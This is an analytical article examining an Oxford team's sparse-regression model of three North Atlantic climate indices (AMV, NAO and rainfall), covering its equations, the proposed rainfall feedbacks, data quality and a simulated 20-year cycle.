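MacLeod calls the result "three simple equations", and Nicoll and colleagues also call them simple in their summary for the journal. They are simple compared with a full climate model. They have only three variables, contain no term more complicated than a square or a product of two variables, and fit on a few lines.

The three equations are hard to understand because each has almost nine terms on average, and most of the terms affect one another through the other two equations. A person can read any single term but can't predict how the whole system behaves by looking at the equations, so the team had to simulate thousands of years to find out.

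The chosen model is not very sparse, since it contains 87% of the candidate terms. The ten-term model, which uses a third of the candidates, is much closer to what the method was designed to find. It also predicted the validation rates nearly as well, since the errors had begun to level off by that point. The algorithm produced sparse equations, but the team rejected them because of how they behaved in the long run.

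The short models are still useful because Nicoll and colleagues treat the terms that remain in the sparsest models as the most likely to be physical. The ten-term, 16-term and 26-term models share several large terms, including the cross terms with rainfall. By the same reasoning, terms that appear only in the longest models deserve less confidence, even though the team needed a long model to get realistic motion.

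### What the people chose and what the program chose

The program's share of the work was narrower than the phrase "AI-discovered equations" in the title of MacLeod's article implies:

| Decision | Who or what made it |
|---|---|
| Which three quantities to use, and the regions to average over | The team |
| Which datasets and years to use for fitting, validation and testing | The team |
| Twelve months of smoothing | The team |
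| The list of ten candidate terms per equation | The team |
| The sample sizes and the range of λ | The team |
| Which terms to keep at each setting | The program |
| The sign and size of every coefficient | The program |
| The requirement for realistic long-run behaviour | The team |
| The final choice of 26 terms | The team, using errors the program calculated |

The program still contributed substantially to the equations. The researchers didn't specify in advance that a positive NAO should go with a falling AMV, or that the rainfall cross terms should have large coefficients. Both features came from the regression, and the first contrasts with some earlier studies, which found that a positive NAO leads to a warmer Atlantic.

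The team's decisions limited what the program could find. Vannitsem told the team that rainfall "probably would not be my first choice of variables" and suggested using the flows of heat and fresh water between sea and air instead. With those variables, the same algorithm would have produced different equations, none containing rainfall. The choice of final model mattered just as much, because a team that stopped at the knee of the Pareto front would have published the ten-term model from the same fits.

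This division of labour is common in equation discovery. Pedram Hassanzadeh led a project that used the method to model how small and large eddies interact in fluids such as the atmosphere and ocean. "AI is not doing all of the discovering, but it is accelerating it," he said in the University of Chicago's *Scientists pair AI and human knowledge to tackle notoriously difficult physics question*. When that project's equations were close but not quite accurate, the scientists went back to the physics. The Oxford team found its short equations unsatisfactory, so it chose longer ones from the set it had already fitted and then used physics to interpret them.

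## What do the three equations say?

Nicoll and colleagues call the 26-term model their "low-order model", and its equations are:

$$\tau \frac{dA}{dt} = -0.29 - 0.18A - 1.75N + 0.67A^2 - 0.11N^2 + 0.67P^2 + 0.51AN - 1.72AP - 2.07NP$$

$$\tau \frac{dN}{dt} = -1.05 + 1.45A + 0.57N - 0.53P - 0.63A^2 + 0.66P^2 - 0.91AN + 2.08AP + 1.74NP$$

$$\tau \frac{dP}{dt} = 0.51 - 0.68N + 0.85A^2 - 0.72N^2 + 0.12P^2 + 0.34AN - 1.44AP - 1.38NP$$

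A is the AMV, N is the NAO and P is rainfall, all in standard deviations from the 1950–2022 average. The right-hand sides give how fast each index is changing at a given moment, as a rate per decade. An index with a rate of +2 won't necessarily gain two standard deviations in the next ten years, because the rate changes as the indices change. The team measured time in decades because it expected the method to capture slow variations. In these units the coefficients are close to 1, which the team took as a sign that the fit had picked up changes over about a decade.

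Seventeen of the 26 terms are squares or products, six contain a single variable and three are constants. Because of the constants, the indices change even at average conditions, when all three are zero. The NAO then falls at 1.05 per decade and the AMV at 0.29, while rainfall rises at 0.51. Every term in the ten-term and 16-term models also appears in this model with the same sign.

### How the sea and the air affect each other

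The two largest single-variable terms are −1.75N in the AMV equation and +1.45A in the NAO equation. A positive NAO pushes the sea temperature index down, and a warm Atlantic pushes the NAO up.

These two terms form a loop. A positive NAO cools the Atlantic, and the cool Atlantic turns the NAO negative. The negative NAO then warms the Atlantic, and the warm Atlantic turns the NAO positive again. Without other influences, one cycle would take about 39 years.

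The minus sign in front of 1.75N is surprising given earlier work. In *Assessing External and Internal Sources of Atlantic Multidecadal Variability*, O'Reilly, Zanna and Woollings (2019) compared about 340 years of Atlantic temperatures, reconstructed from natural records such as tree rings and ice cores, with an NAO index based mainly on early weather instruments in Europe. They found that the AMV followed the accumulated effect of the NAO, with a correlation of 0.65. A quantity that follows a running total rises whenever the thing being totalled is positive, so an equation for the AMV based on that result would contain +N.

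*A delayed oscillator model for the quasi-periodic multidecadal variability of the NAO* (Sun, Li and Jin, 2015) describes a simple model with the same positive effect. In the climate simulation it is based on, a positive NAO strengthens the AMOC, which warms the whole basin. After a delay, the warmer northern Atlantic helps turn the NAO negative, and the cycle takes about 60 years. The Oxford model's two single-variable links have the opposite signs. The feedback loop remains because, with both signs reversed, a change in either index still eventually leads to its own reversal.

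Neither earlier study is conclusive. O'Reilly and colleagues used three reconstructions of the AMV that disagree substantially in some periods. Sun and colleagues studied 300 years of a 1,300-year simulation, and they chose that period partly because its NAO cycle was regular and resembled the historical one. The AMV indices also differ, because O'Reilly and colleagues averaged North Atlantic temperatures without subtracting the global average.

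Nicoll and colleagues answer that their equation has captured a faster process, in which the stronger westerly winds of a positive NAO immediately cool the subpolar Atlantic. The Earth's rotation deflects surface water to the right of the wind, so a westerly wind drives colder water south. This movement is called Ekman transport. The team cites two papers by Khatri and colleagues, from 2022 and 2024, in support. *Post-processed dataset* (Khatri, Williams and colleagues, 2024) provides the data and code for a study of how the NAO affects the Atlantic over decades, based on the ocean's heat budget. Doug Smith of the Oxford team also worked on that study.

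The team also argues that the AMV index mixes several processes with different timescales. Smoothing the index over a decade leaves a signal concentrated in the subpolar Atlantic, where the wind-driven cooling occurs, so the equation may mainly describe that region.

A positive NAO could both cool the sea quickly and warm it years later. According to He and colleagues, the NAO is the main driver of sea temperature changes from year to year, while the causes of the longer swings remain in dispute. The Oxford equations contain only present values, so they cannot directly represent the delayed warming.

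The team's answer explains the sign of the term better than its form. Cooling from a spell of strong wind should level off fairly soon, but in the equation the AMV keeps falling as long as the NAO stays positive, and the −0.18A term that might slow the fall is weak. The model's AMV therefore accumulates the effect of the NAO, much as O'Reilly and colleagues found, but in the opposite direction.

Some evidence suggests that the timing in the model doesn't match the records. The team filtered the simulated and observed indices to isolate swings lasting 10 to 30 years. In the records, the AMV and the NAO are most strongly opposed at about the same time, as expected if cooling is fast. In the model, they are most strongly opposed when the NAO leads by about three years.

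### When does a warm Atlantic raise the NAO?

Rainfall can change both of these links. The products AP and NP are the two largest terms in the NAO and rainfall equations. In the AMV equation, NP is the largest term and AP is the third largest. Nicoll and colleagues suggest that rainfall may act as a "state-dependent coupling parameter", meaning that it alters how strongly the sea and air affect each other, and in which direction.

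The clearest example is the effect of a warm Atlantic on the NAO. Collecting the terms that contain A in the NAO equation gives:

$$A\,(1.45 + 2.08P - 0.63A - 0.91N)$$

With N at zero, the equation gives these rates of change for the NAO, per decade:

| | Dry (P = −1) | Average rain (P = 0) | Wet (P = +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Atlantic (A = 0) | +0.14 | −1.05 | −0.92 |
| Warm Atlantic (A = +1) | −1.12 | −0.23 | +1.98 |
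| Effect of the warming | −1.26 | +0.82 | +2.90 |

These figures and the thresholds below are calculated from the published coefficients and do not appear in the paper. Warming the Atlantic by one standard deviation adds 2.90 per decade to the NAO's rate of change in a wet period and subtracts 1.26 in a dry one. At average rainfall, the NAO still falls when the Atlantic is warm, but more slowly than in a dry period.

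When the Atlantic is close to its average, the A² term is negligible and the effect per unit of warming is 1.45 + 2.08P. This effect is zero at a threshold of P = −0.70. In the shorter models, the threshold is −0.51 with ten terms and −0.69 with 16.

In the full equation, rainfall slightly below normal weakens the NAO's response to ocean temperature but doesn't reverse it. The AP product changes sign at normal rainfall, but the +1.45A term outweighs it until conditions are much drier. MacLeod says in the announcement that the response depends on whether rainfall is "above or below normal", which follows the paper's discussion of the AP product by itself.

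The threshold also depends on how warm the Atlantic already is. A little more warming lowers the NAO's rate when P is below −0.09 if A is +1, or below −1.30 if A is −1. The announcement is therefore nearly right in a warm phase, but a single threshold is a simplification too, and the paper gives no margin of error for it.

Rainfall similarly changes how the NAO affects the AMV. When A is zero, the main effect of the NAO on the AMV is −N(1.75 + 2.07P), which changes sign at a P of about −0.85. In very dry conditions, a positive NAO warms the Atlantic and a warm Atlantic lowers the NAO. Sun and colleagues' model has the same signs but also includes a delay. In wet conditions, both links keep their usual signs and become stronger. Holding P at +1 would shorten the simple loop between the NAO and the AMV from 39 years to about 17.

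### How unusual is a rainfall index of −0.70?

How much the threshold matters depends on how often rainfall falls below it, which is unclear from the paper. Nicoll and colleagues describe dividing each index by its standard deviation and then averaging it over twelve months. Averaging reduces the spread, and they don't mention rescaling the indices again.

If rainfall in one month were unrelated to rainfall in the next, the twelve-month averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.29. In a bell-shaped distribution, a value of −0.70 or lower would then occur less than 1% of the time. Neighbouring months are probably somewhat related, which would make such values more common. If the team did rescale the averages, rainfall would be below −0.70 about a quarter of the time.

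The choice also affects which terms matter most. The AP term outweighs the +1.45A term at P = −1 but offsets less than half of it at P = −0.3. If the smoothed rainfall index usually stayed between −0.3 and 0.3, rainfall would mostly change the strength of the link between the sea and the air, and would rarely reverse it.

The coefficients contain a clue. In a simulation that stays within bounds indefinitely, each index must rise as much as it falls, so each equation's right-hand side must average zero. Multiplying the rainfall equation by 1.5 and subtracting the AMV equation cancels the AN and NP terms. With angle brackets for long-run averages, the result is:

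$$0.97\langle N^2\rangle + 0.49\langle P^2\rangle + 0.44\langle AP\rangle = 1.06 + 0.18\langle A\rangle + 0.73\langle N\rangle + 0.61\langle A^2\rangle$$

The two sides of the equation can balance only if at least one of N and P has a typical size (root mean square) of about 0.6 or more, roughly twice what unrelated months would give.

So either the team rescaled the indices after smoothing them, or the model's swings are probably wider than those in the data it was fitted to. Rescaling seems more likely, because a regression on such small values would not naturally produce such large swings. But the calculation doesn't show how often P goes below −0.70, which could be checked in the published code.

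### How does rainfall itself change?

The rainfall equation has no term in A alone, which is odd, because a warmer sea should produce more rain. It has +0.85A² instead, which is the same for positive and negative values of A of equal size. With N and P at zero, rainfall therefore rises at 1.36 per decade whether the Atlantic is one standard deviation warm or cool.

The difference comes from the −1.44AP term. In a warm Atlantic, this term pulls rainfall down more strongly as rainfall increases. If A stayed at +1 and N at zero, P would settle at about 1.03. In a cool Atlantic, the same term pushes P further from zero. If A stayed at −1 and N at zero, P would balance at about −1.03, but any disturbance would drive it away from that value. The equation therefore links a warm sea to heavy rain, but has no matching stable state for a cool sea and light rain.

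Suppose the Atlantic is in a warm phase, with A at +1 and the other two indices at zero. The AMV is still rising slowly, at 0.20 per decade, while the NAO falls at 0.23 and rainfall rises at 1.36. If rainfall reached +1 before the others had moved much, the AMV would be falling at 0.85 per decade and the NAO rising at 1.98. The rising NAO would then cool the Atlantic further. In the equations, the build-up of rain reverses the warming. The physical reasons for such an effect can't be determined from the regression, which supplies only the coefficients.

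Another study supports some of the squared terms. According to Nicoll and colleagues, a 2025 study led by Vannitsem, who later refereed their paper, also found that the NAO depends negatively on the square of the AMV. This matches the −0.63A² term, which lowers the NAO when the Atlantic is either unusually warm or unusually cool. The 2025 study also found that the AMV depends on its own square and strongly on the square of the NAO. The Oxford model has both terms, but its coefficient for the squared NAO is only −0.11, and neither of the shorter models includes that term.

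### Two wings

The team plotted its 50,000-year simulation of the model in three dimensions, with one axis for each index. Each simulated month is a point, and joining the points in order produces a tangled path that stays within a limited region, called the chaotic attractor.

Nicoll and colleagues compare the shape of the Oxford model's attractor with that of Lorenz's 1963 convection model, which looks like a pair of butterfly wings. The state of Lorenz's model circles one wing for a while, crosses to the other, and later crosses back. The number of circuits before each crossing follows no regular pattern. In the Oxford model, too, paths that run close together separate onto two wings, then return towards the centre, where they can separate again.

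The resemblance is geometric and does not mean that the North Atlantic obeys Lorenz's equations. Each wing in Lorenz's model represents convection turning in one direction, but the Oxford team does not identify the wings in its own model with particular states of the Atlantic. The equations are also quite different, as only two of the seven terms in Lorenz's are products of variables.

Nicoll and colleagues describe a mixture of "transient chaos" (irregular motion that lasts for a limited time) and "strong predictability". In a chaotic model, the two can alternate, because nearby paths separate quickly in some places and stay together in others. Stéphane Vannitsem, who refereed their preprint, was a little more cautious in his report and called the model's behaviour "erratic" and "reminiscent of chaotic dynamics".

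Nicoll and colleagues have since measured how fast nearby paths separate, and they report in a conference abstract that rainfall is more predictable in the AMV's positive (warm) phase. A simple explanation is the −1.44AP term. When A is +1, this term shrinks a small error in the rainfall index at a rate of 1.44 per decade, and when A is −1 it makes the error grow at the same rate. Other terms also affect the error.

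The model's chaotic attractor implies that its average climate differs from the observed one. A small cloud of starting points may stretch into a long, thin shape as the model runs, but on a chaotic attractor of this kind its volume must shrink over time. With the published coefficients, the volume changes at a rate of 0.39 − 1.01A − 0.87N + 0.26P per decade. If all three indices averaged zero over the long run, as they do in the records for 1950 to 2022, the volume would grow. The simulated North Atlantic must therefore be warmer on average than the real one was in those years, have a more positive NAO, or be much drier. If only the AMV differed, its average would have to be at least 0.39 standard deviations above zero.

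## Does rainfall link the ocean and the atmosphere?

Nicoll and colleagues call rainfall a "dynamical bridge" between the temperature of the North Atlantic and the NAO. For this to be right, the sea must affect rainfall, and rainfall must affect air pressure or the sea in return. The records support the first effect fairly well. When the team kept only the swings lasting 10 to 30 years, rainfall followed sea temperature by about a year. This makes sense because air rises more readily over warm water and sheds its moisture as it cools. There is much weaker evidence that rainfall acts back on the sea and the air, and it comes mainly from the products AP and NP.

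### The last terms to go

The team charted which of the 30 candidate terms appeared in each of its 344 models. Most terms disappear as the models get shorter, but AP and NP persist even in very short ones. The A term in the NAO equation and the N term in the AMV equation also tend to remain.

The rainfall equation disappears much sooner, and models with fewer than five terms don't have one. Rainfall can still affect the AMV and the NAO in these models, but if the models are taken literally, it never changes. Nicoll and colleagues suggest that changes in rainfall are too noisy or too weak to stand out in such short models, although the current amount of rain still gives useful information about the sea and the air. They take the rainfall equation in longer models as a sign of active feedbacks from rain.

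The order in which a penalty removes terms is weak evidence that rainfall links the ocean and the atmosphere. The rainfall equation may appear late only because changes in rainfall are hard to fit. That equation also describes what changes the rain, so any effect of rain on the sea and the air has to be in the other two equations.

### Why survival is weaker than confirmation

The terms AP and NP remained in the model across so many refits, which shows that they don't depend on a few unusual months. But refitting can't rule out a coincidence that lasted for years. Suppose rain happened to be heavy during two long periods when the NAO was falling for unrelated reasons. Nearly every random sample would include many months from both periods, so a rainfall term would appear in nearly every model. The team would need data from another period, or from a simulated Atlantic with a different history,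 to detect the coincidence.

Rainfall and the NAO also tend to move in opposite directions in their slow swings, so NP behaves partly like −N², another candidate term. When two candidates overlap like this, the LASSO often keeps one and drops the other because of a small difference in fit. The samples share so much data that this difference recurs in most of them, which can make the term it keeps look more certain than it is.

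The ten-term model contains both products and predicted the rates of change in the 1940s well for its length. This provides some support from outside the training years, but it tests all ten terms together. A more specific test would fit the AMV and the NAO without rainfall, which would cut the list to 12 candidate terms, and check whether the predictions for those two get worse.

Another test would be to replace rainfall with a random series that has the same mixture of fast and slow variation, and count how often the products still appear in the equations. Elsewhere in the paper, the team used this kind of scrambling to generate 10,000 artificial versions of an index and find out how strong a pattern on a map could arise by chance. The paper reports neither test for the equations.

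### Two proposed mechanisms

Nicoll and colleagues propose one mechanism that works through heat in the air and another that works through fresh water in the sea.

In the team's maps, a high rainfall index goes with extra rain around the Azores and in the subtropics. Heat from the condensing rain lowers the pressure near the Azores, so the NAO index becomes more negative. A negative NAO steers storms further south, which brings still more rain to the Azores. The team uses this feedback to explain the +NP term in the NAO equation.

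In the freshwater mechanism, extra rain around the Labrador Sea reduces sinking there, which weakens the AMOC and lowers the AMV index. The winds of a positive NAO also weaken the subpolar part of the circulation for several months. Heavy rain and a positive NAO should therefore cool the Atlantic together, which is how the team explains the −NP term in the AMV equation.

Each explanation fits only half of its term. This table shows how the rates of change respond when rainfall rises from average to one standard deviation above average while sea temperature stays at its average. The figures were calculated from the published coefficients of the 26-term model and do not appear in the paper.

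| State of the NAO | Change in the NAO's rate, per decade | Change in the AMV's rate, per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Negative (N = −1) | −1.61 | +2.74 |
| Positive (N = +1) | +1.87 | −1.40 |

If rain near the Azores lowers the pressure there, it should lower the NAO index whether the index is positive or negative, but in the equation extra rain raises a positive index. If rain weakens the AMOC, it should cool the Atlantic in both cases, yet in the equation it warms the Atlantic when the NAO is negative. Wet periods also tend to coincide with a negative NAO, so heavy rain with a positive NAO, the combination the team explains, is probably less common.

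The heat mechanism could still work if the rain falls in different places at different times, although the team's own maps link a high rainfall index mainly to rain south of Greenland and Iceland. In a positive NAO, storms drop more of their rain near Greenland and Iceland, where the heating would lower the northern pressure and strengthen the positive NAO. A single NP term could then represent both cases, because rain would deepen the low pressure wherever the storms were.

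The freshwater mechanism cannot be defended as simply. Heavy rain may just be a sign of stormy conditions, in which the NAO's winds affect the sea more strongly. The same term would then appear in the equation even if fresh water had no effect.

The team also offers an explanation for the +AP term in the NAO equation. A positive NAO leaves cold water in the subpolar Atlantic and warm water to its south. The sharper contrast strengthens the westerly winds, which should help keep the NAO positive. In the equations, a cool Atlantic can raise the NAO this way only in dry conditions, considerably drier than the AP term alone would suggest. The team concludes that this feedback is strongest when the rainfall pattern already favours a positive NAO.

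### Does heat from rain affect the NAO?

The main support comes from Kolstad and O'Reilly (2024), in *Causal oceanic feedbacks onto the winter NAO*, who used ERA5 data for 1940 to 2022. They found that a certain pattern of sea temperature in November tends to precede a positive NAO later in the winter. The correlation grows month by month and reaches 0.39 in February. To find out what carries the influence, they used mediation analysis, a technique from the social sciences that compares three regressions:

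$$Y = \tau X, \qquad Y = \tau' X + \beta Z, \qquad Z = \alpha X$$

X is the November sea temperature pattern, Y is the NAO in January or February, and Z is a possible link between them, such as rainfall at one spot on the map. The total effect τ equals τ′ + αβ, where τ′ is the direct part, which remains after accounting for Z, and αβ is the part that passes through Z. If the total effect were 0.39 and including rainfall reduced the direct part to 0.10, the other 0.29 would be the part associated with rainfall.

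Kolstad and O'Reilly found that rain off the Iberian Peninsula was an important link between the ocean and the atmosphere in February and a less important one in January. More rain fell there when the NAO was negative, as the heat mechanism requires. Rain south of Greenland and north of Iceland had a similar role with the opposite sign, which supports the idea that rain strengthens the NAO in both its positive and negative states.

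However, the calculation worked equally well when the researchers reversed the last two steps, so that the sea affected the NAO and the NAO affected the rain. They interpret this as a feedback loop. The same statistics could also arise if the NAO moved the storms and the rain moved with them, and the researchers acknowledge that statistics alone can't establish the direction of cause and effect.

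A follow-up study makes this worry more serious. In *Deficient ocean–atmosphere feedbacks constrain seasonal NAO prediction*, Kolstad (2026) added a regression that removes the NAO's simultaneous effect on the intermediate variable. Most of the apparent link through heat flow from the subpolar ocean to the air was the NAO's effect on that flow. For the temperature contrasts that feed storms, a modest part driven by the ocean remained. Kolstad did not apply this check to rainfall, so nobody knows whether the rain off Iberia would pass it.

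Researchers can set the direction of cause in experiments with atmospheric models, but the results conflict. Kolstad and O'Reilly describe a 1999 experiment in which researchers imposed sea temperatures on a model, and the resulting changes in evaporation, rain and heating tended to reinforce the NAO. A drawback is that the sea can't respond to the air, so it can keep supplying heat when a real ocean would soon run short.

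In *Local versus tropical diabatic heating and the winter North Atlantic Oscillation*, Greatbatch and Jung (2007) first worked out how heating in a weather model varied with the NAO, and found that above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, most of it came from rain. They then added this heating to the model as a constant extra source over the North Atlantic alone. A strong heat mechanism should have strengthened the NAO, but the average response suggested a weak feedback in the opposite direction, with the centres of high and low pressure in somewhat different places. This is the most direct evidence against the mechanism, although constant heating doesn't move with the storms as heating from real rain does.

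The effect may also vary from place to place. Woollings, Papritz and colleagues (2016), in *Diabatic heating and jet stream shifts*, compared the ordinary winter of 2008–09 with the following one, when the NAO was extremely negative. The Atlantic jet stream, a band of strong westerly wind that steers storms, moved from about 48°N to 39°N. The heating from rain moved south with it in the eastern Atlantic but stayed over the Gulf Stream in the west. Woollings and colleagues suggest that heating in the west helps hold the start of the storm track in place, while heating in the east has a very different effect on the jet. This contrast is a problem for a rainfall index that adds the two regions together, although two winters can't establish a rule.

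Researchers who study similar shifts of the jet in the Southern Hemisphere have not settled the question either. According to Lu (2024), in *The Role of Cloud Radiative Effects in the Propagating Southern Annular Mode*, they still disagree even about whether heating reinforces or damps the shifts. *Diabatic damping of zonal index variations*, a study of rainfall and the southern jet, is one of the studies that found damping.

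So it is plausible that rain reinforces the NAO within a winter, especially in the eastern Atlantic. None of these studies tested whether it does so over decades.

### Does fresh water from rain cool the Atlantic?

Rain makes the Labrador Sea fresher, but the change may not be large enough to matter beside the other influences on the water's density. Nicoll and colleagues consider it plausible that fresh water accounts for part of rainfall's role, though they cite three studies that attribute the density changes in a roughly 20-year cycle mostly to temperature.

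In *Investigation of the Drivers of Sea Surface Salinity*, Liu, Kwon and Frankignoul (2025) used 3,612 years of output from a climate model (42 runs of 86 years each) and built a much simpler model to separate the causes of changes in surface salinity. In the simpler model, three things change salinity: the balance of evaporation and rain, wind-driven surface currents, and water mixing up from below.

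The deeper the layer that rain mixes into, the less it lowers the salinity. If an extra 10 centimetres of rain falls on a layer 100 metres deep with a salinity of 35 grams per kilogram, the salinity drops by about 0.035 grams per kilogram. If the layer is 500 metres deep, it drops by only 0.007. The Labrador Sea matters to the AMOC because its water mixes to great depths in winter, but this mixing also weakens the effect of rain on its salinity.

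One result from Liu and colleagues supports the idea that rain affects the ocean slowly. A warm patch of sea loses its extra heat to the air, but a fresh patch has no comparable way to lose its extra fresh water through the surface. Fresh patches can therefore last a long time, so a few wet years could slowly change the ocean's circulation.

Other results are less favourable to a link through rainfall. Along the Gulf Stream and its extension towards Europe, the main ocean currents can change salinity up to ten times as much as rain and evaporation do. These currents matter much less in most other regions, but in the Labrador Sea, year-to-year changes in the depth of mixing affect salinity about as much as rain and evaporation do. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that wind-driven currents may matter more than local rain where the NAO is influential. If so, the NAO could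 change the sea's salinity through these currents, without rainfall.

The Oxford rainfall index also leaves out evaporation, so it doesn't measure how much fresh water the ocean gains. In the climate model, the strong winds of a positive NAO increase both rain and evaporation over the subpolar Atlantic. Rain makes the sea less salty and evaporation makes it saltier, so a wet period can still raise salinity if evaporation increases more than rainfall.

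The climate model is only approximate, because its grid is too coarse to resolve small eddies and its North Atlantic is saltier than the real one. Liu and colleagues used a model because long records of salinity are scarce. For now, the case that rain drives decade-scale changes in the AMV through the AMOC looks weaker than the case for the heat mechanism.

### How good is the rainfall record?

A weather model calculated ERA5's rainfall for 60 of the 73 years the team used for fitting. Over the North Atlantic, ERA5's rainfall has a correlation of 0.4 with GPCP, the record based on satellites and gauges, so the two share only about 16% of their month-to-month variation. GPCP also has errors, especially far from any gauge, so ERA5's errors don't account for all of the disagreement.

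ERA5 and ERA20C match much better, with a correlation of 0.89, but this doesn't show that either has the right rainfall. The same centre produced both with versions of its weather model. Two related models given similar pressures and sea temperatures should calculate similar rain, and they would also share any mistake in how they calculate it.

Nicoll and colleagues fitted the equations to twelve-month averages, but the paper doesn't give the correlation between those averages and GPCP. It could be higher than 0.4, because random monthly errors tend to cancel. It could also be lower if ERA5's rainfall drifts slowly as the supply of other observations improves, and in a study of decades such a drift would be more damaging than random errors.

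This limits how far the rainfall equation comes "from observational data", as the paper puts it. The program may have partly recovered the weather model's rules for turning warm seas and storms into rain. This problem affects the AMV and NAO equations less, because they describe changes in quantities that are well observed. If calculated rainfall helps to predict those changes, it must contain some useful information, but that information could be about humidity or storminess in general, which rainfall summarizes.

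The studies that support the heat mechanism don't avoid this problem. Kolstad and O'Reilly also took their rainfall from ERA5, and Woollings and colleagues took their heating from short forecasts by the same centre's weather model. Refitting the equations with GPCP rainfall would be a useful check. The team considered that record too short, and two 20-year cycles are too few to find a good model from scratch, but they might be enough to see whether AP and NP keep their signs.

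### Would another variable have been better?

The referee Stéphane Vannitsem suggested using the flows of fresh water, sensible heat and latent heat instead of rainfall. Sensible heat passes directly from warm water to cooler air, while latent heat leaves the sea with evaporating water. With separate variables for these flows, the equations could help distinguish the heat mechanism from the freshwater one.

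Nicoll and colleagues agreed that this would be clearer. They defended rainfall as a combined stand-in for these processes and as something that matters to people in its own right. They also said that SINDy could easily handle more variables, but that their record was too short to support them. This concern is fair because replacing rainfall with the three flows would give five variables and expand the list of constants, single variables, squares and products from 30 candidates to 105.

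The team could avoid that objection by swapping variables instead of adding them. One fit could replace rainfall with the fresh water entering the sea, and another could replace it with latent heat, so each would still have 30 candidates. If the products remained in one fit but not the other, the team would have a reason to prefer one mechanism. The team would still need better data, because the flows in ERA5 also depend on its weather model. Latent heat leaving the sea also doesn't quite match the heat mechanism, because vapour can travel a long way before it condenses and warms the air.

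A study that used a different method offers some support for including squares and products in general. In *Nonlinear causal dependencies as a signature of the complexity of the climate dynamics*, Vannitsem and Pires (2025) estimated how much information passes between eight climate patterns across the tropics, the North Pacific and the Atlantic. They found clear signs of influences that involve squares and products, but only on timescales longer than a year. The influences they found on shorter timescales were all linear, meaning that the effect is proportional to the cause. This fits the Oxford team's decision to smooth the data and include squares and products. But the study covered patterns such as the AMV and the NAO, so it doesn't confirm the terms that contain rainfall.

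The Oxford model may also be missing something from outside the Atlantic. Vannitsem and Pires regard regional patterns as local parts of a global system. Greatbatch and Jung found that heating over the tropical Pacific had a robust effect on the NAO in their model, unlike heating over the North Atlantic. The link appeared in runs based on sea temperatures for 1982 to 2001 but not in those for 1962 to 1981, because conditions in the tropics had changed. If the Pacific affects both Atlantic rain and the NAO, rainfall could appear in the equations as a proxy for the Pacific. Adding one index for the tropical Pacific would double the list of candidate terms to 60, which is a lot for 73 years of data, but it would show whether the rainfall terms remain in the equations when Pacific terms are also available.

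## Where does the 20-year cycle come from?

In the long run of the 26-term model, Nicoll and colleagues found a strong peak at 20 years in the power spectra of all three indices. To see whether the real Atlantic has the same rhythm, they calculated spectra for the monthly records from 1900 to 2022, joining ERA20C to ERA5 at 1950. The model and the records share several cycle lengths:

| Cycle length | In the model | In the records |
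|---|---|---|
| 7.7 years | Missing | Strong in the NAO |
| 13.5 years | Small peaks in the NAO and rainfall | NAO and rainfall |
| 15.5 years | AMV | AMV |
| 20 years | Strong in all three | Significant in the NAO and rainfall, borderline in the AMV |
| 29 years | Rainfall | Rainfall |
| 35 years | Strong in the AMV and NAO | AMV and NAO |
| 50 to 70 years | Poorly represented | The main swing of the AMV |

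A significant peak is one that stands out above red noise, a kind of random drift in which slow changes are larger than fast ones. The sea surface drifts in this way even if it has no cycles at all. He and colleagues describe it with a simple equation:

$$C\frac{dT}{dt} = -\lambda T + F$$

T is how far the sea temperature is from normal, F is the random heating and cooling by the weather, C is the heat needed to warm the upper ocean by a degree, and λ is the rate at which a warm sea loses its extra heat. Quick changes in the weather mostly cancel out before the water has time to respond, while slow ones add up. The spectrum therefore rises smoothly towards longer periods and then levels off, without a peak.

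The 20-year peak in the records is only moderately strong evidence of a real cycle. A record of 123 years can distinguish about a dozen cycle lengths between 8 and 40 years. If the team used the usual 95% threshold, one or two peaks across the three indices would probably pass it by chance. The indices are also related, so a chance peak in one could easily appear in another.

The match between the model and the records isn't independent evidence either, because the team had already used two-thirds of the months in the observed spectra to fit or choose the model. The 73 training years contain fewer than four 20-year cycles, and the years from 1900 to 1939 add only two more.

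The team attributes the poor match at 50 to 70 years to the short training record, and for that reason describes its model as one of decadal variability. The lack of faster cycles is harder to explain. The model has no significant peaks below 8 years, although the training data contain nine repeats of the 7.7-year cycle, far more than of the 20-year cycle. Averaging over twelve months weakens a 7.7-year cycle by only about 3%, so it can't be the cause.

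### In what sense is the cycle emergent?

Nicoll and colleagues call the 20-year cycle emergent because they fitted the equations to month-by-month changes and never specified a cycle length. They find it "quite remarkable" that such a fit recovered swings lasting decades.

A simple example makes this less surprising. Suppose two indices follow a perfect 20-year cycle, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Each index changes at a rate of 3.14 times the other's value per decade, with a minus sign in one of the two equations. A regression on the monthly changes would find that number, which also determines the period, because a full cycle takes 2π/3.14 decades, or 20 years.

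A regression on short-term changes can pick up a long cycle if the training data contain one. The cycle can fairly be called "emergent" in the sense that the team did not put it in by hand. But the regression would have picked up the 20-year swing since 1950 even if that swing were a coincidence.

### The proposed mechanism

The team's explanation starts with the subpolar Atlantic cooling quickly during a positive NAO. Their maps of this stage show a band of cold water in the subpolar region, a warm band to its south, and another cold band in the subtropics.

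Over the following years, a stronger AMOC and changes in the subpolar gyre (a broad loop of currents south of Greenland and Iceland) bring more warm water north. On the maps, warmth builds up in the Labrador Sea and the wider subpolar region six to eight years after a positive NAO. In the filtered AMV index, the warming is greatest after eight to ten years.

This late warming counteracts the early cooling. Nicoll and colleagues suggest that this produces a damped oscillation, which dies away unless something renews it. The ocean currents would set the length of the cycle, and the NAO would keep it going. They are less sure why the NAO has a 20-year cycle of its own. They suggest that North Atlantic sea temperatures and the heat released by rain are involved, but leave the details to later work.

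The 26-term model can't contain this mechanism in the form the team describes, because its equations use only the present values of the three indices. Its 20-year cycle must come from how the indices affect one another at each moment. The team argues that the model's own irregular motion takes the place of random weather. That may be right, but the model could also produce the correct period through a different mechanism from the one in the real climate.

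### Does the timing match?

In swings that last 10 to 30 years, the model's AMV responds to the NAO about three years later than the observed AMV does, and the model's rainfall index is also about three years late.

The −1.75N term in the AMV equation probably explains much of this mismatch. If this were the only term, the AMV would keep falling until the NAO returned to zero, a quarter of a cycle (five years) after the NAO's peak. The other terms seem to shorten the lag to three years. All the models with more than 20 terms have similar timing, so choosing another of them would not reduce the mismatch.

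To isolate these swings from monthly weather and long-term trends, the team used a band-pass filter, which removes faster and slower variations. The filter is symmetric. It uses data from before and after each date equally, so it doesn't shift the peaks in time. The team also treated the model and the records in the same way, so the three-year mismatch is unlikely to be a product of the filter.

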